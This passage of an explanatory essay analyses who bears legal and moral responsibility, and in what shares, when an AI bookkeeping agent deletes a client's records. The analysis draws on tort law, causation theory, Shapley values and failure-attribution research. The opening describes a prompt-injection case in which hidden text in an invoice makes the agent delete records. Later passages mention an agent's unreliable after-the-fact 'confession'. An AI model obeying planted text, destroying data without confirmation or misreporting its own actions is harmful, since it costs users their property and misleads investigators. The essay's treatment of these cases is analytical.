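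A stranger can also supply the harmful instruction. Suppose someone sends the client an invoice with hidden text instructing any AI agent to delete all older records. The user uploads the invoice and asks the agent to file it, and the agent follows the hidden text. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The user's request was unambiguous, so the flaw that matters is the model's tendency to treat text in a document as an instruction. The upload is a but-for cause of the harm, but the user had no reason to suspect anything and is not at fault.

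Under the traditional rule, the client could probably claim only against the stranger, whom it may never find. The scope-of-risk approach seems better here. Protection against prompt injection exists because strangers plant instructions on purpose, so a developer or deployer that carelessly left it out shouldn't escape liability just because a stranger planted them. Similarly, a burglar's intent to steal doesn't excuse a security guard who left the door unlocked.

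### Missing and removed safeguards

People are usually not liable for failing to prevent a harm they could have prevented. The main exceptions are for people who have a special status, have undertaken to help or have created the danger. A security researcher who noticed the flaw and told nobody would probably not be liable to the client. The deployer is more likely to be liable, because it put the agent to work on the records and arguably undertook to look after them and created the danger.

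A party that removes a safeguard is more exposed to liability than one that never added it. Suppose the developer supplies a lock on permanent deletions, and the deployer switches it off because it slows the agent down. Philosophers call this double prevention, because the deployer prevents something that would have prevented the harm. Courts often treat double prevention as causing the harm, as when someone stops a lifeguard from saving a swimmer, and disabling the developer's lock looks similar. But they sometimes treat it as an omission if it only allows the harm. A deployer that stopped providing free backups of its own would be closer to this case, like a lifeguard who goes home.

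Switching off the lock wouldn't automatically relieve the developer of responsibility, since the deployer didn't intend the loss. But if the developer had clearly warned against switching it off, the client might struggle to show that the developer had been careless at all.

It can be very hard to prove that a missing safeguard would have worked. If a crewman drowns after falling from a tug with no life preserver, nobody knows whether his shipmates would have thrown one in time. A missing confirmation prompt raises the same doubt. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of its prompts. If the bookkeeper would have been as likely to approve the deletion, a prompt had only a 7% chance of saving the records, and the client can't show that leaving it out probably made a difference. Some courts in effect ask only whether the conduct affected the chance of harm. By that test, leaving out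 the prompt matters because it raised the chance of deletion from 93% to 100%.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, judge such cases by what the system should have done. They consider systems that refer uncertain decisions to a human reviewer. If the AI doesn't refer a decision, they hold the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible for a mistake, even if the reviewer would have made it too. By this standard, the deployer would be responsible for omitting the prompt even if the bookkeeper would certainly have approved the deletion. That is a reasonable criticism of the deployer's design, but it doesn't show that the design caused the loss. The share assigned to the AI also has to be reassigned to somebody who can pay it.

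When two safeguards are both missing, courts may hold nobody liable. Suppose restoring the records requires both an encrypted copy that the deployer should have made and a password that the user should have kept, and neither did so. Each can say that doing its duty would have made no difference, yet each omission is a cause under the NESS test. The structure is the same as with the two fires, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts mostly hold nobody liable for such omissions, even if everyone had a duty to act. Wright describes these as the most conceptually difficult cases of causation.

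In the original case, the deployer and the user are better described as having given bad instructions than as having failed to act, just as a driver who fails to brake has still driven into someone. But both could argue that their ambiguities were omissions, because each failed to specify whether to archive or delete the records. If a court agreed, both might escape liability.

### The problem of many hands

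The three parties in the deleted-records case may themselves be large organisations. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the resulting difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which was about governments. One can set it out as an argument:

1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they contributed to it, could have known about it and could have acted otherwise.
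2. In a large organisation, many people contribute to an outcome, and each of them knows about and controls only a small part.
3. So nobody meets these conditions for the outcome as a whole.
4. Therefore, nobody is morally responsible for the outcome.

For example, one engineer at the developer may have chosen the training data that produced the flaw, a tester there may have recorded the 4 deletions, and a manager may have set the launch date without reading the report.

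Thompson rejected the conclusion and judged each person by their own contribution, knowledge and freedom to act. Blaming only the person at the top can mean blaming someone who knew nothing, and blaming everyone equally would treat a tester who raised the alarm like a manager who ignored it. On Thompson's view, people can be responsible for an outcome without controlling all of it, so the step from 3 to 4 fails. The fact that somebody else would have done the same is not an excuse either, just as the user's ambiguity is still a cause even though the deployer was vague too.

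Responsibility is harder to assign when the tester reasonably assumed that managers read the reports, and the manager reasonably assumed that testers would speak up about anything serious. The fault then lies in how the company divided the work, and with whoever was supposed to organise it. If nobody had that job, it may be impossible to blame any individual fairly.

The law can still hold the company responsible. Mukherjee and Chang cite *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), in which a court added together what different employees knew and attributed the total to the bank. It isn't clear that this works when the knowledge is split between companies. If the developer knows that its model deletes records when given vague instructions, and the deployer knows that its users write vaguely, neither knows enough to see the danger until one tells the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of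 Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems grow more complex.

### The responsibility gap

An AI system may also do something that nobody in any of the companies could have predicted. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines which learn leave some harms without a responsible person:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
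2. A learning machine can act on rules that its manufacturer did not write and cannot predict, and its operator often cannot supervise it.
3. So, for some of the machine's actions, nobody has enough control.
4. Therefore, it is unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, and concludes that morality and law must address the gap in responsibility.

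The argument relies on an ambiguity about what kind of control responsibility requires. If it requires control over each action, the first premise is false, because a drunk driver can't predict whom the car will hit but still deserves blame for hitting them. If it requires only control over whether people are exposed to a known risk, the third step doesn't follow. The developer of the bookkeeping model can't predict which request will trigger a deletion, but it knows that about 4 in 10,000 ambiguous requests do, and it can decide whether to release the model and whom to warn.

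Matthias anticipates part of this reply and answers that statistics don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. That is true, but a person doesn't need such a guarantee to be responsible for taking a risk. Matthias also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly disclosing the dangers, and calls this "a different point", though it is close to the main point in the case of the deleted records.

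The second premise also has a weakness. Matthias includes cases in which human supervision is impossible only "for economic reasons". A deployer that removes human review because it costs too much has chosen to give up control and can be responsible for that choice.

A gap remains when nobody could have discovered the danger with reasonable care. Matthias accepts that this already happens with ordinary machines. If a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost, for example through taxes or insurance. Learning machines may make such accidents much more common. But Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Under strict liability, a developer can owe compensation for a defect it isn't to blame for.

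### Finding human fault in an AI system's conduct

Mukherjee and Chang propose to narrow the gap by using an AI system's behaviour and design as evidence about the people behind it. They call their approach "operational agency". They don't want to make AI systems legal persons, since companies could then blame a "person" with no money. Instead, a court would examine three features of the system:

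- its goals, as evidence of what the people behind it intended
- its predictions, as evidence of what they could have foreseen
- its safeguards, as evidence of how much care they took

The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, with an arrow for each relevant interaction. It would label each arrow "heavy", "moderate" or "light" by its legal significance. In the main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material. The developer had ranked speed above legal compliance, and the system logged a warning of probable copyright infringement before it went ahead. The developer's arrow is heavy and the user's is light. If the user had told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, both arrows would be heavy.

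In the deleted-records case, the bookkeeping agent's log might contain the line "No second copy found; deleting". That would be strong evidence of a poor safeguard, because the agent had detected the danger and nothing stopped the deletion. It would be weaker evidence of what the developer could have foreseen, because the agent produced the line long after release. Similar lines from earlier tests would be better evidence of that. A court should also be wary of explanations that an agent writes afterwards, like the "confession" in the PocketOS accident, because they may not describe what caused the deletion.

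Mukherjee and Chang go too far when they suggest that developers should be treated as knowing the risks described in a model's training data, though they leave the precise limits to the courts. Large language models learn from an enormous amount of public text, which describes almost every known danger, so this standard would make nearly every accident foreseeable.

Mukherjee and Chang state that their framework does not address factual causation, which is a separate requirement. A court could therefore label the deployer's and the user's arrows "moderate" and still need the NESS test, or something like it, to answer the objection that each ambiguity made no difference. The labels are also qualitative judgements, so two judges could draw the same graph and weigh its arrows differently.

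Logs, like frank risk assessments, can be used as evidence against the people who produce them. A system that never checks for a second copy leaves no incriminating log entry about one, so its developer has a reason to omit the check. A court can discourage this by treating the missing check as a failure of care in itself.

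## Dividing responsibility by formula

Computer scientists and economists have devised formulas that turn facts about causes into numbers, which a court could use to divide the client's $100,000 loss. The arithmetic is easy to check, but choosing the inputs is harder, and small changes to them can shift tens of thousands of dollars from one party to another.

### The degree of responsibility

Someone who votes for the winner of an election seems less responsible for the result if the vote was 11–0 than if it was 6–5. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, express this as a number:

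degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the act became a but-for cause. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each winning vote has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other votes would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6. An act that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

In the deleted-records case, the model's flaw is already a but-for cause, so the developer's degree of responsibility is 1. The user's ambiguity would become a but-for cause after one change, precise instructions from the deployer, so the user's degree is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the deployer's is also 1/2.

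These degrees add up to 2, so they can't serve directly as shares of the loss. If each party paid its degree times the loss, the client would receive 200,000 dollars, twice the loss. Scaling the degrees down to 50%, 25% and 25% would fix the total, but nothing in the definition justifies doing so. Halpern warns that the degree doesn't behave like a probability. It is more useful for ranking causes than for dividing the loss.

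Even the ranking is incomplete because, as Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, the formula considers only the size of the smallest set of other changes and ignores how many such sets exist. A party that could have prevented a harm with the help of any one of five others gets 1/2, the same as a party that needed the help of one particular person, although the first party had more ways to prevent the harm.

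Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes account of what someone knew. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person considered possible, weighted by how likely they thought each was. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) illustrates it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

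Suppose the deployer knew about the flaw when it wrote its standing instructions, and expected half of its users' requests to be vague. When the flaw takes effect, the ambiguity in the deployer's instructions has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the request is precise and 1/2 if it is vague, so the deployer's degree of blame is the average, 3/4. If the deployer sincerely believed that the model never deleted anything, its degree of blame would be 0, even if it had never read the developer's documentation.

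### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains from cooperation, and it works equally well for losses. The parties' contributions are added one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the party whose contribution first makes the total enough to cause the loss bears all of it. Each party's share is the average of what it bears across all the orders.

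As a formula, the share of party i is the sum, over every group S that doesn't include i, of:

[|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parties, and |S| is the number in the group S. v(S) is the harm the group's contributions would have caused if everyone else had behaved properly. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is the harm i adds to theirs.

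With three parties, there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Party that completes the loss |
|---|---|
| Developer, deployer, user | Deployer |
| Developer, user, deployer | User |
| Deployer, developer, user | Developer |
| Deployer, user, developer | Developer |
| User, developer, deployer | Developer |
| User, deployer, developer | Developer |

Adding the developer brings about the loss in four of the six orders, and adding the deployer or the user does so in one each. The developer therefore owes 2/3 of the loss, or $66,667, and the deployer and the user owe 1/6 each, or $16,667.

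Now suppose the model deletes records only if the request and the standing instructions are both ambiguous. All three contributions are then necessary, so the loss occurs only when the last one is added. Each party is last in two of the six orders, so each owes 1/3 of the loss, or 33,333 dollars.

The shares changed because the deployer and the user no longer duplicate each other. In the original case, either of them could supply the ambiguity, but only the developer could supply the flaw. Now all three contributions are necessary. The deployer's and the user's shares have doubled for the same vague wording because the developer's model responds to it differently. That increase is hard to defend as a measure of how badly they behaved, but it makes more sense as a measure of how much the harm depended on them.

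Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. They justify it with three axioms:

- Efficiency: the individual shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- Symmetry: swapping the parties' names makes no difference.
- Strong monotonicity: if a party adds at least as much to every group's blame in one case as it does in another, its share is at least as large.

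The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three axioms. Anyone who objects to the resulting division of responsibility must therefore reject an axiom or dispute the inputs.

Efficiency is the easiest axiom to reject. The philosopher David Cooper compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and can't be credited to each one separately. That may be true of moral blame, but it is a weaker objection to dividing the client's loss, because somebody, even if only the client, has to bear every dollar of it.

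### Cost, knowledge and intention

Friedenberg and Halpern tried to solve a problem much like the one with the two ambiguities. In their example, a hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that restraint would be pointless, and overfishes too. If blame depends on the difference each fisherman could have made alone, nobody deserves much blame, even though together they wiped out the fish.

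They therefore begin with the blame of groups:

group blame = reduction in the probability of the harm × (N − extra cost)/N

The reduction is what the group could have achieved by coordinating, and the extra cost is what coordinating would have cost its members. If the group had several alternatives, the formula uses the one that gives the highest blame. N sets how much weight cost receives. Fishermen who share no language could hardly have coordinated, so their group has little blame, but a group that could have agreed on fines at little cost has a lot.

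If precautions are free and everyone knows the facts, this method also gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 in the deleted-records case. It counts the groups that could have prevented the loss rather than those that could have caused it, but the averages are the same.

Each party's share of the blame depends on how much it would have cost that party to act differently. Suppose that removing the flaw would have cost the developer 50,000 dollars, while precise wording would have cost the others nothing. If N is 100,000 dollars, the developer's individual blame is halved, and each of the three parties has a 1/3 share. If N is 1 million dollars, the developer's share is 63%. Friedenberg and Halpern leave N open, and the choice between these two values makes a difference of about 30,000 dollars to the developer.

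Hand's formula gives a court deciding a negligence claim a reason to consider cost. Under that formula, a party is not at fault for omitting a precaution that costs more than it saves, whereas in Friedenberg and Halpern's formula a higher cost reduces blame gradually.

Blame also depends on what people know or ought to know. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a seven-member committee rejects a bill that everyone wanted to pass. One member who voted no thought each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, and gets a blame score of 0.073. If the member had thought the chance was 40%, the score would be 0.125, because group action would have seemed more important. Even a member who voted yes gets 0.022 for not pressuring the others.

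If blame always depended on a party's own beliefs, a developer could escape it by never testing its model. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that it can be better to use the beliefs a party ought to have had, as people do when they judge a drunk driver who felt safe to drive. This is sensible, but the formula then depends on a standard of care that has to come from outside it.

Neither the degree of responsibility nor the Shapley value accounts for intention. A user who chose vague wording in the hope of destroying the records would owe the same 1/6 as one who was vague because they were in a hurry. Intention should surely count, and the simplest way to include it is to decide before the calculation whether one party acted badly enough to bear the whole loss.

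### Players and proper conduct

Before calculating a Shapley value, someone has to list the players and decide what each should have done. The table shows how much the result depends on these choices. Each row after the first changes one assumption in the original case.

| Assumption | Developer | Deployer | User | Another party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 67% | 17% | 17% | – |
| The company hosting the records is also a player | 42% | 8% | 8% | 42% |
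| Vague requests are proper use | 100% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Vague requests are proper use, and the deployer should have guarded against them | 50% | 50% | 0% | – |
| The developer is two firms, both at fault | 83% in total | 8% | 8% | – |
| The deployer is also the user | 50% | 50% in total | – | – |

The hosting company did nothing wrong, but without its service the agent would have had no records to delete. If the calculation compares the company's conduct with not taking part at all, the company is as necessary as the developer and owes 42%. If it compares the company's conduct with proper conduct, the two are the same, so the company adds nothing to any group and owes nothing.

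This mostly answers an objection from Qi and colleagues that Shapley methods assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. They do if each party's work is compared with its absence, so a deployer that handles most of the work would be blamed for being useful. If the comparison is with the same work done properly, a careful contributor receives no blame, however large its contribution. The objection still partly holds, because among parties that did fall short, the formula assigns blame by causal importance and ignores how far each one fell short. The developer's share is 67% whether its flaw was an oversight or something it had known about for a year.

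If the standard for the user makes the user blameless, a careless deployer can escape responsibility too. Suppose people are entitled to type "tidy up the old records" without further explanation. The user then bears no responsibility, but the vague request remains as a background fact. Since that request was enough to trigger the flaw, the deployer's vague instructions made no difference, and the developer owes everything.

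A better description of proper conduct avoids this. A deployer that knows its customers write vaguely should perhaps do more than write precise instructions, such as making the agent archive old records. If archiving would have saved the records whatever the user typed, the deployer and the developer were both necessary for the loss, and each owes half. The formula doesn't determine which description is right, although the choice changes each one's share by 50,000 dollars.

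Splitting a firm into two legal entities also changes the result, even if the model, the instructions and the loss stay the same. Suppose one company trains the model and a sister company sells access to it. Each should have caught the flaw, and the records would have survived if either had. With four players, the two sister companies owe 5/12 each, or 83% together, and the deployer's share falls from 17% to 8%.

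Whether parties owe less as one player or as several depends on how their contributions combine. The sister companies would save about 17,000 dollars by being one player, because both of their failures were necessary. The deployer and the user owe less as separate players. If the bookkeeper had built the agent, one party would have written both ambiguous texts and would owe 50%, compared with a combined 33% for the two separately. Dividing the loss first between corporate groups and then within each group could prevent companies from merging or splitting to owe less, but someone would still have to decide which companies form a group.

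### Sequences of decisions

The calculations so far don't include timing. Baier and colleagues discuss a familiar example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, Billy isn't a cause of the breakage, so his degree of responsibility is 0. Under one of the game-based measures they describe, each gets 1/2, and they see reason to prefer that result because the two acted in the same way on the same information. This result is appealing for moral blame but less so for compensation, because a user whose request arrived at 9 a.m. would have to pay for records that a clean-up had already deleted at 2 a.m.

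Later decisions may also respond to earlier ones. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) describe a bodyguard who puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have seen that antidote and poisoned the water. The researchers propose a definition under which the bodyguard's choice is not a cause. It allows an action to be part of a cause only if the person who took it would have had the same information in the comparison situation, and it requires that the comparison involve no unnecessary changes.

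They also correct a perverse feature of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which can be lower for an agent that is more persistent in doing harm. Suppose an AI agent deletes some records, and would have tried again if the first attempt had failed. Saving the records would have required two changes to its behaviour, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. An agent that would have given up after one attempt gets 1. The revised formula gives both agents 1.

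To see how often the definitions disagree, the researchers simulated a card game between two teams of two, using 50 games for each of five deck sizes. In at least half of the six-round games, the Halpern–Pearl definition misclassified two or more of the 12 decisions made by the team under study, according to the researchers' own rule about information. Correcting such errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112% in the most affected games, depending on the formula. The choice of definition can therefore greatly affect how much responsibility each player is assigned.

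An earlier paper by the same researchers looks at a team's average performance instead of a single bad outcome. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define the total blame as the gap between the best the team could have achieved and what it did achieve. They prove that no method of dividing it can have all four of these properties:

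- The shares add up to the total.
- Parties that contribute equally receive equal shares.
- A party that contributes nothing receives nothing.
- A party's share never rises because it improved its own conduct while the others carried on as before.

The Shapley value lacks the last property. In one simulation, two programs controlled the same character on a grid, and one could override the other's moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. Under the Shapley value, the overriding program could have received less blame by acting on a wrong model of its partner than by acting on a correct one. If deployers paid for harm by this formula, a deployer might likewise owe more after making its service safer.

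The researchers' alternative, "average participation", gives up the first property and satisfies a weaker version of the last. In the deleted-records case, it assigns 33% to the developer and 19% each to the deployer and the user, and leaves 29% unassigned. That gap may be acceptable for scoring software agents, but here it would leave the client about $28,600 short.

Responsibility is harder to divide when chance affects the outcome. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) considers two self-driving cars that approach a junction in snow and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and the second a 0.6 chance. Even if both had braked, there would have been a 0.12 chance of a crash (0.2 × 0.6), so the cars are responsible for only the remaining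 0.88. To calculate v for a group, Mu and Najib keep that group's conduct as it was and assume that everyone else does their best to avoid the harm. The Shapley value then assigns 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second.

The car with the better grip bears more responsibility because its braking would have helped more. Likewise, if retraining could only have halved the chance of the records being deleted, the developer's share would fall from 2/3 to 1/3, and the others' would rise to 1/3 each. This is fair to a developer facing a problem that nobody can fully solve but too lenient on one that never learned how to fix its models, so the calculation should use what a competent developer could have done.

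Mu and Najib prove that the shares of responsibility they calculate add up to the avoidable part of the risk, that parties with equal influence get equal shares, and that a party with no influence gets nothing. They also show how agents could weigh their own responsibility against their rewards when choosing actions. The paper contains no experiments. Its method requires a complete model of who could have done what and with what probability, and the number of groups to check doubles with each additional party.

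### Finding the facts in logs

Investigators of a real accident start without such a model, but they usually have a log. Many AI products now use teams of language-model agents that pass work to one another. Researchers are testing whether software can read the log of a failed task and find the agent and step responsible. The best-known test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people have labelled the decisive error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes three methods that the creators of Who&When tried: giving a language model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly narrowing the search by half. Even the leading models of the time were poor at finding the step responsible.

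Newer methods are better, but finding the step is still much harder than finding the agent. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reported the best results so far for finding the step on both parts of Who&When, using a method that models how errors spread from step to step. When the researchers had a language model screen the logs directly, it found the right agent in 53% of the hand-crafted cases and the right step in 19%. In the automatically generated cases, it found the right agent in 42% and the right step in 29%. In *StepFinder*, Zhu (2026) used a small specialised system that also outperformed language-model methods at finding the step, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

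A method that identifies the wrong agent about half the time is nearly worthless as evidence against a company, although an engineer can still use it because checking a suggestion takes a few minutes.

Some of the difficulty comes from disagreement about which step to blame. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. Suppose one agent in the bookkeeping service turns "tidy up" into "remove" at step 3, and another deletes the only copy at step 9. The earliest error is at step 3, but the loss becomes inevitable only at step 9, because until then an agent could have asked the user. If different firms supplied the two agents, the choice of definition would determine which firm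 gets the blame.

People who label logs can also disagree about which action was at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this disagreement as legitimate and has several experts label each log and explain their reasons. That seems right for accidents with several causes. A method that has to choose one culprit can't represent the deleted-records case, and it may leave out the deployer's standing instructions because they are not a step in the log. An analysis of more than 1,600 logs, summarised in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, found that poor coordination and system design did as much harm as the errors of individual models. Whoever assembled the team may be at fault for those coordination and design failures.

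A log can be more useful as a starting point for experiments. The deployer can restore a copy of the records and run the same task a hundred times with each combination of vague and precise wording, whereas nobody could rerun the accident in Hand's case with a man on board the barge. Suppose the agent deletes the records in 90 runs when both the user's request and the standing instructions are vague, in 60 when only the request is vague, in 30 when only the standing instructions are vague, and never when both are precise. If a model without the flaw would never delete them, the Shapley value assigns half of the responsibility to the developer, a third to the user and a sixth to the deployer. The user's share is now twice the deployer's because a vague request led to more deletions than vague standing instructions did.

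With a hundred runs, each of these rates is uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points. In their 2021 simulations, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that using a best guess about a party's conduct in the Shapley formula typically assigned that party too much blame, and more so as uncertainty grew. They suggest using the lowest share consistent with the evidence. This protects each party from overpaying, but again leaves part of the loss with the client.

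The experiment also depends on the developer. The deployer can rewrite the instructions itself, but it needs access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn. It also needs a comparison model without the flaw, which may not exist. The closest substitute is probably a competitor's model from the same period, but the developer could reasonably object that the two differ in many other ways.

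## How the law turns responsibility into payment

The formulas based on causation assigned two-thirds of the deleted-records loss to the developer. A court that compares how careless each party was may divide it quite differently. Suppose it finds the developer 30% at fault, the deployer 50% and the user 20%, and the user has no money. The client's recovery on the 100,000 dollar loss then depends on whether the developer or the deployer has to cover the user's share.

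### When one party cannot pay

Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. The client gets 30,000 dollars from the developer and 50,000 from the deployer, and never receives the other 20,000.

Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the whole 100,000 dollars from any one of the three. It will probably choose the developer, which is likely to have the most money. The developer can then claim contribution from the others. It gets 50,000 dollars from the deployer and nothing from the user, so it ends up paying 50,000 dollars. If the client had chosen the deployer instead, the deployer would have recovered 30,000 dollars from the developer and ended up paying 70,000.

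A third rule removes this element of luck by dividing the missing share among the other parties in proportion to their fault. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model statute for US states, takes this approach. The ratio of the developer's fault to the deployer's is 30 to 50, so the developer covers 7,500 dollars of the user's share and the deployer covers 12,500.

| Rule | Client receives | Developer's final cost | Deployer's final cost |
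|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 80,000 dollars | 30,000 dollars | 50,000 dollars |
| Joint and several, client collects from the developer | 100,000 dollars | 50,000 dollars | 50,000 dollars |
| Joint and several, client collects from the deployer | 100,000 dollars | 30,000 dollars | 70,000 dollars |
| Reallocation in proportion to fault | 100,000 dollars | 37,500 dollars | 62,500 dollars |

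The differences grow if the deployer also goes bankrupt. The client then gets 30,000 dollars under several liability. Under the other rules, the developer pays all 100,000, more than three times its share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, where a defendant that is 1% at fault must pay 99,000 dollars because it has much more money than the one that is 98% at fault.

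Several liability avoids this apparent unfairness to the richer defendant by leaving the loss with the client, who is usually the least at fault. The developer's flaw was also a cause of the whole loss, not just 30% of it. The percentage reflects the developer's conduct relative to the other parties', and it would have been higher if they had behaved better.

US states have made different choices. In California, Proposition 51, which voters approved in 1986, makes defendants jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as the cost of reconstructing records, but only severally liable for losses such as emotional distress. Colorado applies several liability to both. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Civil liability cases* makes an exception only for people who "consciously conspire and deliberately pursue a common plan" to commit a wrong, which doesn't describe a developer and a deployer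 that merely do business together. The client could therefore collect 100,000 dollars in California and 80,000 in Colorado on the same verdict.

A Colorado court can also assign fault to people the client has not sued. If the client sues only the deployer, the deployer normally has 90 days to name the developer and the user as at fault. If the court accepts the same percentages, the client gets 50,000 dollars from the deployer and has to sue the developer for the rest. A client who has never heard of the company that developed the bookkeeping agent's model may learn about it this way, but by then the client has to add that company as a defendant or file a new lawsuit.

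Some states compromise by making a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 51%, the deployer in this example is one point below it, and the client gets 80,000 dollars. If the court had put the deployer at 51% and the developer at 29%, the client could have collected all 100,000 dollars from the deployer. One percentage point therefore changes what the client can collect by 20,000 dollars, although nobody can measure carelessness that precisely.

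### When the client shares the fault

The client in the deleted-records case did nothing wrong, but suppose it had promised the bookkeeper that it would keep its own backup and then forgotten. The court now assigns 10% of the responsibility to the client, 27% to the developer, 45% to the deployer and 18% to the user.

Under comparative negligence, the court deducts the client's share, leaving 90,000 dollars. The client can collect all of that from the developer under joint and several liability, or 72,000 from the developer and the deployer together under several liability. Under the 1977 model statute, the client bears part of the user's unpaid 18,000 dollars and receives about 87,800.

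Under contributory negligence, an older rule that a few states such as Maryland and Virginia still use, the client recovers nothing because any fault on its part bars the claim. Other states bar a claim only when the victim's share of the fault is large enough. Nguyen and colleagues describe one version in which a victim who is at least 50% at fault recovers nothing. Under that version, the client could recover up to 51,000 dollars if it were 49% at fault, but nothing if it were 50% at fault.

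Jurors may not know how much their percentages affect what the claimant collects. In Colorado, the judge must explain how the split between the claimant and the defendants affects payment, but must not explain the effect of the split among the defendants. A juror there could shift ten percentage points of responsibility from the developer to a user with no money, believing that this only affects how the defendants settle up among themselves, and reduce what the client collects by 10,000 dollars.

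### Employers and AI agents

The user's share is a problem only because the bookkeeper is self-employed and has no money. If an accounting firm employed the bookkeeper, the firm would owe the user's 20,000-dollar share under vicarious liability, and the client could recover the full amount under any of the rules. If the client employed the bookkeeper, the bookkeeper's fault would generally count as the client's own, so the client could recover at most 80,000 dollars, even under joint and several liability.

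An employer may also have been careless itself, for example by never training its staff to use the agent. In 2017, Colorado's supreme court held that an employer could avoid a claim for its own negligence by admitting vicarious liability for its employee's. The legislature has since reversed that ruling, so the client can now pursue both claims and use both to investigate what happened inside the firm. The client can't recover the same loss twice.

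Because the bookkeeping agent isn't a legal person, vicarious liability doesn't extend to it, and a court can't assign it a percentage of the fault. Colorado's statute lets the court count the fault of a "person" outside the lawsuit, so the deployer can name the developer but not the model.

In California, a deployer cannot avoid liability by arguing that its AI agent caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. These defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others were at fault.

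Judges may find it hard to tell the forbidden argument from one about foreseeability, such as "nobody could have predicted that the agent would do this", because the two are so similar. The law also removes only that one excuse and doesn't impose strict liability, so a client who can't prove fault, a product defect or some other ground of liability still gets nothing.

### Several parties under the EU Directive

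The European Union's Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the client's business records, so this example returns to the user who has the agent sort a friend's personal papers, which the agent deletes. Suppose the friend's loss is also 100,000 dollars, and the three parties are at fault in the same proportions.

Article 8 determines whom the friend can claim against if the product is defective:

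- The manufacturer of the product, which here is the deployer. A company that puts its own name on somebody else's agent also counts as the manufacturer.
- The manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective, which here is the developer of the model.
- Anyone who counts as a manufacturer because they substantially modified the product.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the claim is against the fulfilment service provider, a company that does at least two of the jobs of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the product.

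A deployer that integrated the model, or agreed to its integration, is liable for damage caused by a flaw in the model as well as for the deployer's own mistakes. It remains liable even if the developer hid the flaw. An injured person can therefore claim against a deployer in Berlin when the developer is in California.

The developer has a defence that the deployer lacks. Under Article 11, a component maker is not liable if the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. The developer could argue that the deployer designed an agent with permission to delete files and told it to clear out old ones. That defence would be strong if the model had only followed a clear instruction to delete, but it is weaker here because the model itself deletes files when it is unclear whether it should.

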